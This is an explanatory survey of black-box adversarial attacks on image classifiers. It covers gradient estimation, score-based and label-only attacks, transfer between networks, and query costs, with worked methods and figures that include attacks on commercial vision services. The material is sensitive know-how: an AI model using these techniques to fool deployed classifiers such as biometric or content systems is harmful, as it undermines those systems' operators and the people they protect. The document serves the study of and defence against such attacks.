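# Black-box adversarial attacks on neural networks: how they work, why they transfer, and whether decision boundaries have too little entropy

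## What a black-box attack is, and what needs explaining

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. A person usually doesn't notice the change, but the program might now call a panda a gibbon. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the program's inner workings. Some attackers send pictures to the program and learn from its answers, while others never contact it until the altered picture is ready. Both approaches work, and it is not obvious why. More than a decade after the first reports, theorists are still trying to explain why such small changes exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses this question for one common family of image networks.

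### Classifiers, scores and gradients

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 in total. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. MNIST, a small and widely used test collection of handwritten digits, has ten labels, while ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a thousand.

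A neural network classifies an input x by computing a confidence score f_k(x) for every possible label k and returning the label with the highest score. The scores are normally scaled to add up to 1, like probabilities. The label carries much less information than the scores. Someone who sees only the label "panda" cannot tell whether panda's score was 0.99 or 0.51.

The network computes the scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, which depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs the network on many examples with known labels and measures its error with a loss, a single number that is small when the correct label scores high. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To choose the direction of each adjustment, it computes a gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss rises or falls as each weight changes.

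An attacker can turn the same calculation around by holding the weights still and taking the gradient with respect to the input. There are now 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest of all attacks on this, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The method changes every number in the image by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, so that each change pushes the loss up. This method produced the example of the panda and the gibbon, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints. It takes one gradient calculation,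 but that calculation requires the network's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have.

### The decision boundary and the size of a change

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's predicted label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) subtracts the original label's score from the highest score among the other labels. The difference is negative while the original label wins, zero at the boundary, and positive once another label has overtaken it. An attack succeeds when a small change to the original image moves it across the boundary.

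What counts as short depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number. Suppose an attacker brightens every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by one level out of 255. The size of this change is 1/255, about 0.004, in L-infinity and √150,528 / 255, about 1.5, in L2. An L2 limit of 1.5 would also let the attacker change just two numbers from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 1/255 rules that out, because no number can change by more than one level.

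An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that stays within a stated limit in a stated norm and makes the classifier err. The limits vary widely. Goodfellow's ε of 0.007 for the panda corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after the network has rescaled it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use a limit of 16/255, now common in their part of the field, which lets every number in the image move up or down by as many as sixteen levels. Other researchers set no limit and report the smallest change that worked. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which of these rules was used.

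The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, so the attacker's task is to find a direction that causes errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, made that network misclassify every digit.

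Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one wrong label chosen in advance. Szegedy and colleagues slightly altered a set of assorted photographs so that their network labelled them all "ostrich". Targeted attacks are harder, and much harder for an attacker who sees only the network's answers. With 5,000 queries per ImageNet picture, Chen and colleagues reached a median L2 distance of 2.30 for untargeted attacks, an average of about one and a half levels per number. For targeted attacks the median was 38.79, or about 25 levels.

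### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) assumes that this attacker also knows the training data. NIST explains that researchers study this scenario to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker who can't see the target model's weights is in the best position when the model returns a confidence score for each label. The attacker sends the model an input and reads the scores it returns. Each input and its answer make up a query, and an attack that uses the scores is called a score-based attack. If changing an image lowers the score for "panda" from 0.91 to 0.90, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the label is still correct.

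A label-only (also "decision-based" or "hard-label") attacker sees just the predicted label. This is closer to what commercial services offer. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), cloud vision systems and biometric recognisers often return nothing else. Labels alone are also much harder to work with, because almost everywhere in the space of images a small change leaves the label as it was, so the attacker learns something only close to the decision boundary.

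The last kind of attacker gets no answers from the target model. This attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network they own and whose weights they therefore know, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial input made on one model to fool another.

This order ranks attackers by their access to the target, which doesn't quite match how difficult the attack is. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs generally needs a good surrogate, and therefore suitable training data, which a label-only attacker can do without. Some cases are mixed. Some attackers use their queries to train a surrogate, and NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers who know, say, a network's design but not its weights. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. With unlimited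 queries, an attacker would know the classifier's function exactly, so the attack would no longer be black-box.

Attackers can make only a limited number of queries. Each query may cost money, and Chen and colleagues noted that a service could treat a burst of near-identical pictures as fraud. They also reported that Google's vision service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate 5,000 queries take under three minutes, so such a limit would hinder an attack on thousands of pictures more than an attack on one.

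### From spam filters to hosted models

The idea is older than the current generation of networks. NIST lists early instances from 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and from 2004, when other researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, Szegedy's and one led by Battista Biggio, independently used gradients to find adversarial inputs for neural networks, and both needed white-box access.

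Szegedy and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that many of the images they had altered to defeat one network defeated networks with other designs or other training data. This suggested that the perturbations were not just accidents of one network's training. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues added that when several models misclassify the same adversarial input, they often give it the same wrong label.

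If adversarial inputs transfer between models, an attacker does not need the target's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked models hosted by outside companies this way. They queried the target for labels on a small set of images, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and used the surrogate to choose more images to query. Then they made adversarial inputs on the surrogate by white-box methods and sent them to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. (NIST describes these queries as score-based, but according to the paper the attackers saw only labels.) *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google, after label queries for 800 inputs. It also reports transfer between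 quite different kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

These were real services, but fairly easy targets. The researchers had ordered the models for their own accounts, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that training a surrogate on synthetic queries had worked only for data with little variety within each class, such as MNIST. Their Boundary Attack needs no surrogate. It starts from an image that the target already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, checking the target's label after each step. It was the first effective label-only attack on networks of ImageNet scale, and they also ran it against two commercial recognition models from Clarifai. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) then attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which Google had trained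 on its own large data sets and sold ready for use.

### Two puzzles

One puzzle is why black-box attacks need so few queries. An attacker who sees only the model's scores could imitate the white-box method by slightly changing one number in the image and querying again to measure the slope for that number. A full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image would take 150,528 such queries, and a careful attack uses many gradients. Yet NIST reports that recent attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure must depend heavily on the data and on the size of change allowed. Harder images take more queries, but still far fewer than a full gradient. In the tests of *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), the score-based method from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needed about 2,800 queries on average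 for the most difficult 5% of ImageNet images.

When the model returns only labels, the attacker has even less information to work with. The attack of Chen and colleagues uses one bit from each answer, whether the attack has succeeded or not, so 5,000 queries supply at most 5,000 bits. Recording just "up" or "down" for every number in the image takes 150,528. The attacker therefore either needs far less than the full direction or knows a good part of it before the first query. Success is far from assured with few queries, but it is surprising that 100 are ever enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that two versions of a new label-only attack on ResNet-50, a standard image network, succeeded 14.5% and 18% of the time within 100 queries, and 67.5% and 63.5% of the time within 5,000.

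The other puzzle is transfer, meaning that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. This is surprising because networks that start from different random weights and learn from different examples might be expected to have different weak points, particularly since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Szegedy and colleagues tested for transfer by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two separate halves and training a network of the same design on each. They altered test images just enough for the first network to get every one wrong. The second network got 5.9% of these wrong, compared with 2.4% for images with random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the enlarged size.

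Current attacks transfer much better, on much harder images. Wang and colleagues made adversarial inputs on ResNet-50 and tested them, with no prior queries, on seven other undefended networks, four of which used the newer transformer architecture. A basic iterated version of the fast gradient sign method fooled these networks on 7.5% to 36.5% of the images. GRA, one of the refined methods, fooled them on 46.3% to 84.6%. One network's weaknesses are evidently a fair guide to another's, though how good a guide depends on the attack method and the pair of networks.

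Głuch and Urbanke propose that an attacker needs more queries when the decision boundary has higher entropy. Entropy here measures how uncertain the boundary remains to someone who knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training sample or the random seed. If the boundaries of trained networks have little entropy, an attacker could know much about a network's boundary before sending the first query.

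## Attacks that read the model's confidence scores

Almost any small change to an image changes the confidence scores a little, and an attacker who measures enough of these changes can estimate the gradient. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly reduced the number of measurements needed, and some of the best attacks no longer estimate a gradient.

### Finite differences and ZOO

In an untargeted attack, the number to push below zero is often F(x), the correct label's lead over its strongest rival. To find out how F responds to the i-th number in the image, the attacker raises that number by a tiny amount h and queries, lowers it by h and queries again, and divides the difference by 2h:

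∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per number. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it takes 301,056. The attacker can roughly halve this by comparing each changed image with the original, which needs only one query, but the estimate is then less accurate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives Google's price at the time as $1.50 per 1,000 images, so a gradient of 301,056 queries would cost about $450.

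*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids estimating the whole gradient at each step. The attack picks 128 of the image's pixel values, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, changes those values and moves on to another batch. It also uses the logarithms of the scores. A well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one label, so a rise in another label's score from 0.0006% to 0.0012% is hard to detect in the raw scores, but it raises the logarithm as much as a rise from 30% to 60% would. Later attacks also used logarithms. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, removing the logarithm from the attack raised the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 from 107 to 579.

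On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance of 0.20, against 0.18 for the white-box attack it imitates. On ImageNet, it fooled Inception-v3, a widely used image network, on 88.9% of 150 images, with an average L2 distance of 1.20, about three times the white-box figure. Chen and colleagues reported rounds and running time, not mean or median queries, but their limit of 1,500 rounds allowed up to 384,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks on ImageNet needed far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel that had already resisted the untargeted attack, and the network first classified it as a "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

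### Random directions

A slope along one coordinate concerns a single number in the image. *Natural evolution strategies*, the method that *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* brought to this problem in 2018, changes all the numbers at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, with one value from a normal distribution for every number in the image, and queries the image with σu added and again with σu subtracted, where σ is small. From n such pairs the attacker computes

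ĝ = (1 / 2σn) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of F along uᵢ. Multiplying uᵢ by this slope gives a vector that points somewhat uphill but mostly sideways. Averaging over many draws cancels the sideways parts and leaves the gradient. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimisation without gradients, explains that this is strictly the gradient of a smoothed F, meaning F averaged over noisy copies of the image. One estimate takes 2n queries whatever the size of the image, which is why *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate against software that reads text from full-resolution document images.

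For a fixed number of queries, the estimate is less accurate on larger images. With n random directions in a space of d dimensions, and n much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(n/d). The 2018 attack used 50 queries per step, or 25 pairs, on images of 268,203 numbers. The cosine was therefore about 0.01, which means the estimated gradient was almost perpendicular to the true one. But the small gains from successive steps add up, while their random errors largely cancel.

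At each step the attack moved every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and then cut back any value that was more than 0.05 from the original (the L-infinity limit), or about 13 levels out of 255. It made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Finite differences would need 46 times as many queries to estimate one gradient at this image size. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports the same success rate and a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of images take very many queries. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was 99.6% and the mean was 4,910 queries.

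How the random values are drawn makes little difference. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that choosing plus or minus one at random works about as well as drawing from a normal distribution. Knowing something about the gradient in advance helps much more. *Prior Convictions* (2018) uses the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes and that the gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the step before. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the untargeted version of this attack on ResNet-50 with the limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 98.6% of images with a median of 136 queries. Other attacks search a smaller set of directions or take a first guess at the gradient from a surrogate model.

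### Trying a change and keeping it if it works

Guo and colleagues' attack, SimBA, works without the estimate. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA takes a step of 0.2 in that direction and keeps it if the correct label's score falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step. If neither step lowers the score, it moves on to another direction. Because the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never reuses one, T kept steps give an L2 distance of at most 0.2√T, by Pythagoras' theorem. After 400 steps, the distance is at most 4.

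Such a crude search works because many directions lower the correct label's score. In a test on one ImageNet image, a step forward or backward lowered it for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of directions made of broad, smooth waves. Guo and colleagues argue that when an image is close to the decision boundary, many directions lead there, so the attacker doesn't need to find the best one.

On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 944 queries, a mean of 1,665 and an average L2 distance of 3.98. The version that adds smooth waves lowered the median to 582 and the mean to 1,283, but failed slightly more often. Targeted attacks that changed one pixel at a time always succeeded, with a median of 7,038 queries.

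While SimBA builds up its perturbation in small steps, Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses nearly the whole permitted change from the start. Its L-infinity version covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by the full limit. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour within it up or down by the full limit, and keeps the new image if the correct label's lead shrinks. Each trial uses one query. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and later squares get smaller on a fixed schedule.

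The squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network slides a small square window over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For a given number of changed pixels, a square patch completely fills the window at more positions than any other shape, so it can produce the largest change in the most places. In tests on ResNet-50, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, and 73 when it changed the same number of pixels in one-colour squares. Starting from the stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

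With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every ImageNet image tried, using a median of 11 queries. On Inception-v3 it failed on 0.3% of images and used a median of 24 queries. On VGG-16-BN, an older convolutional network, the median was 1, so for at least half of the images the stripes the attack starts with were enough, and the single query only confirmed that they had worked. Designing those stripes required some general knowledge of convolutional networks, but not access to VGG-16-BN's weights.

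Square Attack can beat attacks that use the true gradient, because some networks have gradients that are too flat or irregular to follow even though adversarial inputs lie nearby. On one such MNIST network, with an L2 limit of 2, a strong white-box attack with 100 restarts left 59.8% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 16.7%. Black-box methods that estimate the gradient have the same difficulty as the white-box attack. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, reports that these methods are better at finding the smallest change that works, while gradient-free search is better within a fixed limit, especially in L-infinity.

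### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent figures come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, which tests SimBA, Square Attack and its own method, RIBA, on the same images. To get more information from each query, RIBA stores every perturbation it has tried with its result, and trains a very small network to predict the results of untried perturbations. Before it queries the target again, it uses these predictions to make 120 adjustments to the distribution from which it draws the next perturbation.

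The table gives the success rate within 10,000 queries, followed by the median and, in brackets, the mean number of queries. All the attacks are untargeted. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that splits the image into tiles and relates them to one another.

| Target network | L-infinity limit | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.8%; 116 (233) | 100%; 67 (147) | 100%; 50 (107) |
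| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 84.8%; 1,021 (1,567) | 99.6%; 31 (221) | 99.2%; 66 (239) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 80.4%; 690 (1,154) | 99.9%; 102 (204) | 100%; 79 (311) |

Progress since 2020 has been modest by this measure. Square Attack still has the lowest median on Inception-v3, close to the one its inventors reported. On the transformer, RIBA has a lower median than Square Attack but a higher mean. Square Attack's median is more than three times as high on the transformer as on Inception-v3, which fits the explanation that its stripes suit convolutional networks.

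These networks had no defence, but the same researchers also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial inputs. RIBA succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, with a median of 414 queries per success. A white-box attack with 10,000 gradient steps also succeeded on 18, so RIBA's low success rate was probably due to the network's robustness rather than a lack of information.

Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, partly because most papers average the queries over successful attacks only, which makes an attack that fails on the hard images look more efficient than it is. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks on Inception-v3 with an L2 limit of 5, the smooth-wave version of SimBA averaged 651 queries per successful attack and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every tested attack succeeded,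 SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

The norm matters just as much. A perturbation that shifts every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 has an L2 size of about 19, nearly four times the limit of 5 in those L2 tests. Under that tighter limit, Square Attack needed a median of 170 queries on ResNet-50 instead of 11. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, consider Square Attack the best of the earlier score-based methods but find that it does poorly when the permitted change is small. Their attack uses scores to estimate the gradient at the decision boundary, then searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original image.

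Other recent records were set under still other rules. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports success on every image with ViT-B/16, at 1,620 queries, and on 99.9% with VGG19-BN, at 477, but in these tests it could change a pixel by any amount. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports complete success within 3,500 queries, but its maximum L-infinity change was slightly above the limit its competitors observed. *STROKE* (2026) limits the area of the image that the attacker may cover. One of its comparisons takes the rival attacks' results from an earlier paper, as *STROKE* acknowledges, and a second uses reruns of the rivals. *BlackboxBench* (2023) provides a common code base with 16 score-based attacks to make such reruns easier.

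### Google Cloud Vision and the missing scores

In all of these tests, the attacker is assumed to see a score for every label. Google Cloud Vision returned at most ten labels, the number varied from image to image, and the scores didn't add up to 1. Google had not published the full set of labels either. An untargeted attack can still work under these limits, because the labels whose scores it needs to lower are on the list. For a picture of a rifle, Ilyas and colleagues lowered the highest score among all labels related to guns.

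They also wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog", but the list it returned for that photograph did not include "dog", so they had no score to raise and no slope to measure. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post for their research group, LabSix, describes their solution. The attack starts with a photograph of a dog, for which the service does return a dog score, and gradually turns it into the skiers. It alternates between two steps. The first moves the image as close to the photograph of the skiers as it can while keeping "dog" on the list. The second uses random directions to raise the dog score, so that the image can move closer again. In the final image, no pixel value differed from the photograph of the skiers by more than 0.1, or about 25 levels. The image looked like skiers, but Google's first label for it was "Dog", with a score of 91%.

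This was a single picture, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives no query count for it. The paper does give counts for Inception-v3, in the harder case where the attacker sees only the top label and its score. With the limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, a little over four times as many as when the attacker sees all the scores.

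Guo and colleagues later attacked the same Google service on 50 random images, with the easier goal of removing each image's original top three labels. SimBA lowered the highest of those three labels' scores and reached the goal for about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at Google's price. The attack depends on scores that respond consistently to small changes in the image. A provider could disturb the scores, for instance by rescaling them at random, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes.

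## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Small changes to an image rarely alter its predicted label except near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks search mostly there. The attacker starts with an image that the target model gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like the original, and tries to move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

### Walking along the boundary

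Brendel and colleagues start their Boundary Attack from random noise, redrawing it until the target labels it differently from the original image. For a targeted attack, they start from a photograph that the target places in the desired class. In each round, the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps it at the same distance from the original, then moves it a short way straight towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the target still misclassifies it, and otherwise returns to the previous image and tries another random direction.

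The attacker adjusts the length of both moves. From a point next to a flat boundary, about half of all random sideways moves should stay on the wrong-label side. If the share is much lower, the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If it is half or more, the attacker lengthens them. The attacker also lengthens the inward move when it usually succeeds, shortens it when it usually fails, and ends the attack once it has shrunk to almost nothing.

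Progress is fast at first and then very slow. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, a typical pixel value in the starting noise differed from the photograph by about 95 levels out of 255. The difference fell to 6 levels after 1,828 queries and 1.7 after 8,272, but reaching 0.3 took 200,667. Running the attack to the end on ResNet-50 took 1.2 million queries per image on average.

The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median L2 distance was about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for the slower Carlini and Wagner attack, both of which are white-box. DeepFool needed only 37 gradient calculations. Hiding the gradient gave networks little protection against the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues tested networks trained by defensive distillation, which pushes the scores so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient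 almost vanishes. The fast gradient sign method failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked, with perturbations about 8% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed move, although a failure shows which side of the boundary the new image is on. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses this information from many images to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Each round has three steps.

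1. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search. They query the midpoint between the current wrong-label image and the original, keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat. For a CIFAR-10 image, 18 queries are enough to narrow the gap to less than a hundred-thousandth of its starting length.
2. From this boundary point, the attacker sends a batch of probes, which are copies of the image with tiny random changes. They add up the changes that gave a wrong label, subtract the ones that gave the original label, and take the result as the estimated normal. The first round uses 100 probes, and round t uses 100√t.
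3. The attacker moves the image along the estimated normal, further into the wrong-label region, and halves the move if it overshoots into a region with the original label. The next round's binary search then brings the image back towards the original.

Stepping away from the boundary and then moving back towards the original brings the image closer to the original. Suppose the boundary is a flat ceiling, the original is a point on the floor, and the current image is on the ceiling, off to one side. The attacker moves the image straight up and then moves it in a straight line towards the original. This line crosses the ceiling nearer to the spot directly above the original, which is the closest boundary point. Chen and colleagues proved that, with the exact normal and a sufficiently smooth boundary, the image converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right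 angle. A curved boundary may have several such points, and the attack may settle at one that isn't the nearest.

The precision of the binary search has to match the size of the probes. If the image is too far from the boundary, all the probes get the same label and the attacker learns nothing about the normal. Larger probes would cross the boundary more easily, but the boundary's curvature could then distort the estimate of the normal.

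Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. After 1,000 queries, the median L2 distance was 36.86 for the Boundary Attack and 9.75 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 2.71 and 0.84. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of images within 1,000 queries, a rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000.

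### How accurate the estimated normal is

The accuracy of the second step follows from a short calculation. Suppose the boundary is flat around the current point. Let each probe u have d independent values from a standard normal distribution, and choose the axes so that the first one, u₁, lies along the true normal. (The probes' overall size makes no difference on a flat boundary.) The label y is +1 if u₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative. From B probes, the attacker computes

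v = (1/B) · Σᵢ yᵢuᵢ

Along the normal, y·u₁ is simply the absolute value of u₁, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Along any other axis, the label is independent of the probe's value, so the products are as likely to be positive as negative and their average shrinks towards zero, with variance 1/B. There are d − 1 such axes, so the squared length of v's sideways part is about (d − 1)/B. The cosine of the angle between v and the true normal is the part along the normal divided by the whole length:

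cos ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + (d − 1)/B) = 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2B))

For large d, this is about 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)). *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) proves a more general version that also covers targets whose labels are sometimes random. The table gives the cosine for two image sizes.

| Probes | CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) | 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | about 0.02 | about 0.003 |
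| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

With 100 one-bit answers, the attacker gets an estimate whose cosine with the normal is 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. That angle is large, but a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would come that close to the normal less than once in 100 trillion tries.

At the boundary, labels are also almost as useful to the attacker as scores. If each probe returned the exact slope along its direction instead of only its sign, the same calculation would give 1/√(1 + d/B). The label-only attacker therefore needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many random directions for the same accuracy. Its main disadvantage is having to find the boundary first and return to it after every step.

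Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made HopSkipJump's steps more accurate by using up to five times the usual number of probes. Each step then made more progress, but the distance reached for a given total number of queries hardly changed. This fits the formula, because quadrupling the number of probes only doubles the cosine while B is much smaller than d. They also found that HopSkipJump worked about equally well with probes several orders of magnitude larger than usual, which suggests that the boundary is fairly flat. Measuring its curvature directly can test this.

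The number of dimensions matters much more. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 probes for a CIFAR-10 image and 79,000 for the larger image. If the attacker knew a 1,000-dimensional subspace that contained the normal, they could draw all the probes from it, and 1,000 would replace d in the formula. For the larger image, 100 probes would then give a cosine of 0.24 instead of 0.02.

### Searching over directions

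Ray search turns the problem around. The attacker picks a direction v, travels from the original image x along it, and measures how far away the boundary is:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the target mislabels x + r·v

The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest g. Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so the attacker can again reduce a number in small steps. However, finding each exact value of g takes a binary search, typically ten or more queries.

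*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compares the main versions. OPT, the earliest, estimates the gradient of g by nudging the direction at random many times and measuring the new distance to the boundary each time. Sign-OPT avoids most of those queries by testing only one point after each nudge, at the old distance along the new direction. If the target mislabels that point, the boundary must be at least as close in the new direction. Sign-OPT combines these yes-or-no answers the way HopSkipJump combines its probes, and typically uses 200 nudges per step.

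RayS, designed for the L-infinity norm, does not estimate gradients. It considers only directions in which every number in the image goes up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all pluses. It flips the signs in one half of the list, then in the other half, then in each quarter, and so on with smaller blocks, and keeps a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. Most flips don't bring it closer, and one query at the current distance is enough to reject them, so RayS runs the binary search only for those that do. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, RayS reached a median L-infinity distance of 8/255 with less than a tenth of the queries HopSkipJump needed.

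The list of signs that RayS builds comes to resemble the signs of the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses, even though RayS never computes a gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, proves a lower bound on this resemblance under smoothness assumptions. The bound weakens each time the search picks a block that isn't the best available.

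The same paper's attack, DPAttack, improves on the all-plus start. Raising every number in a photograph is a poor way to fool a network because the boundary in that direction is far away, at an average L-infinity distance of 0.518 (about 132 levels) on ResNet-50. DPAttack instead generates noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photograph and keeps only its signs, which reduces the average distance to 0.078 (about 20 levels). Generating this noise requires no queries, so general knowledge of images and networks accounts for much of the improvement. DPAttack then flips runs of identical neighbouring signs together. A 224 by 224 image has only about 6,000 to 20,000 of these runs, depending on a setting, compared with 150,528 separate numbers.

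### How far the cost has fallen

Debenedetti and colleagues report that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to produce reliably small perturbations, and that later attacks reduced this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their measurements, RayS needed a median of 328 queries for an untargeted attack on an ImageNet photograph with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. With only 100 queries, the two versions of DPAttack had success rates of 14.5% and 18% on ResNet-50.

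Such comparisons depend a good deal on how researchers set up the older attacks. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack reached a median L2 distance of 10 on ResNet-50 after 4,555 queries, while Chen and colleagues found that it was still at 31.95 after 5,000. Debenedetti and colleagues used some improved settings from earlier work, which may explain part of the gap.

Targeted attacks still take many queries. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label must first find a direction that leads to it, and on ImageNet the all-plus direction that RayS starts from is almost useless for this. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a photograph of the desired class instead. It rotates, crops or recolours the photograph or adds noise to it, then records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the image under attack. These signs form the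 direction, and one query tests whether it leads to the desired label. If it does, the search continues as in RayS; otherwise, the method alters the photograph in another way and tries again.

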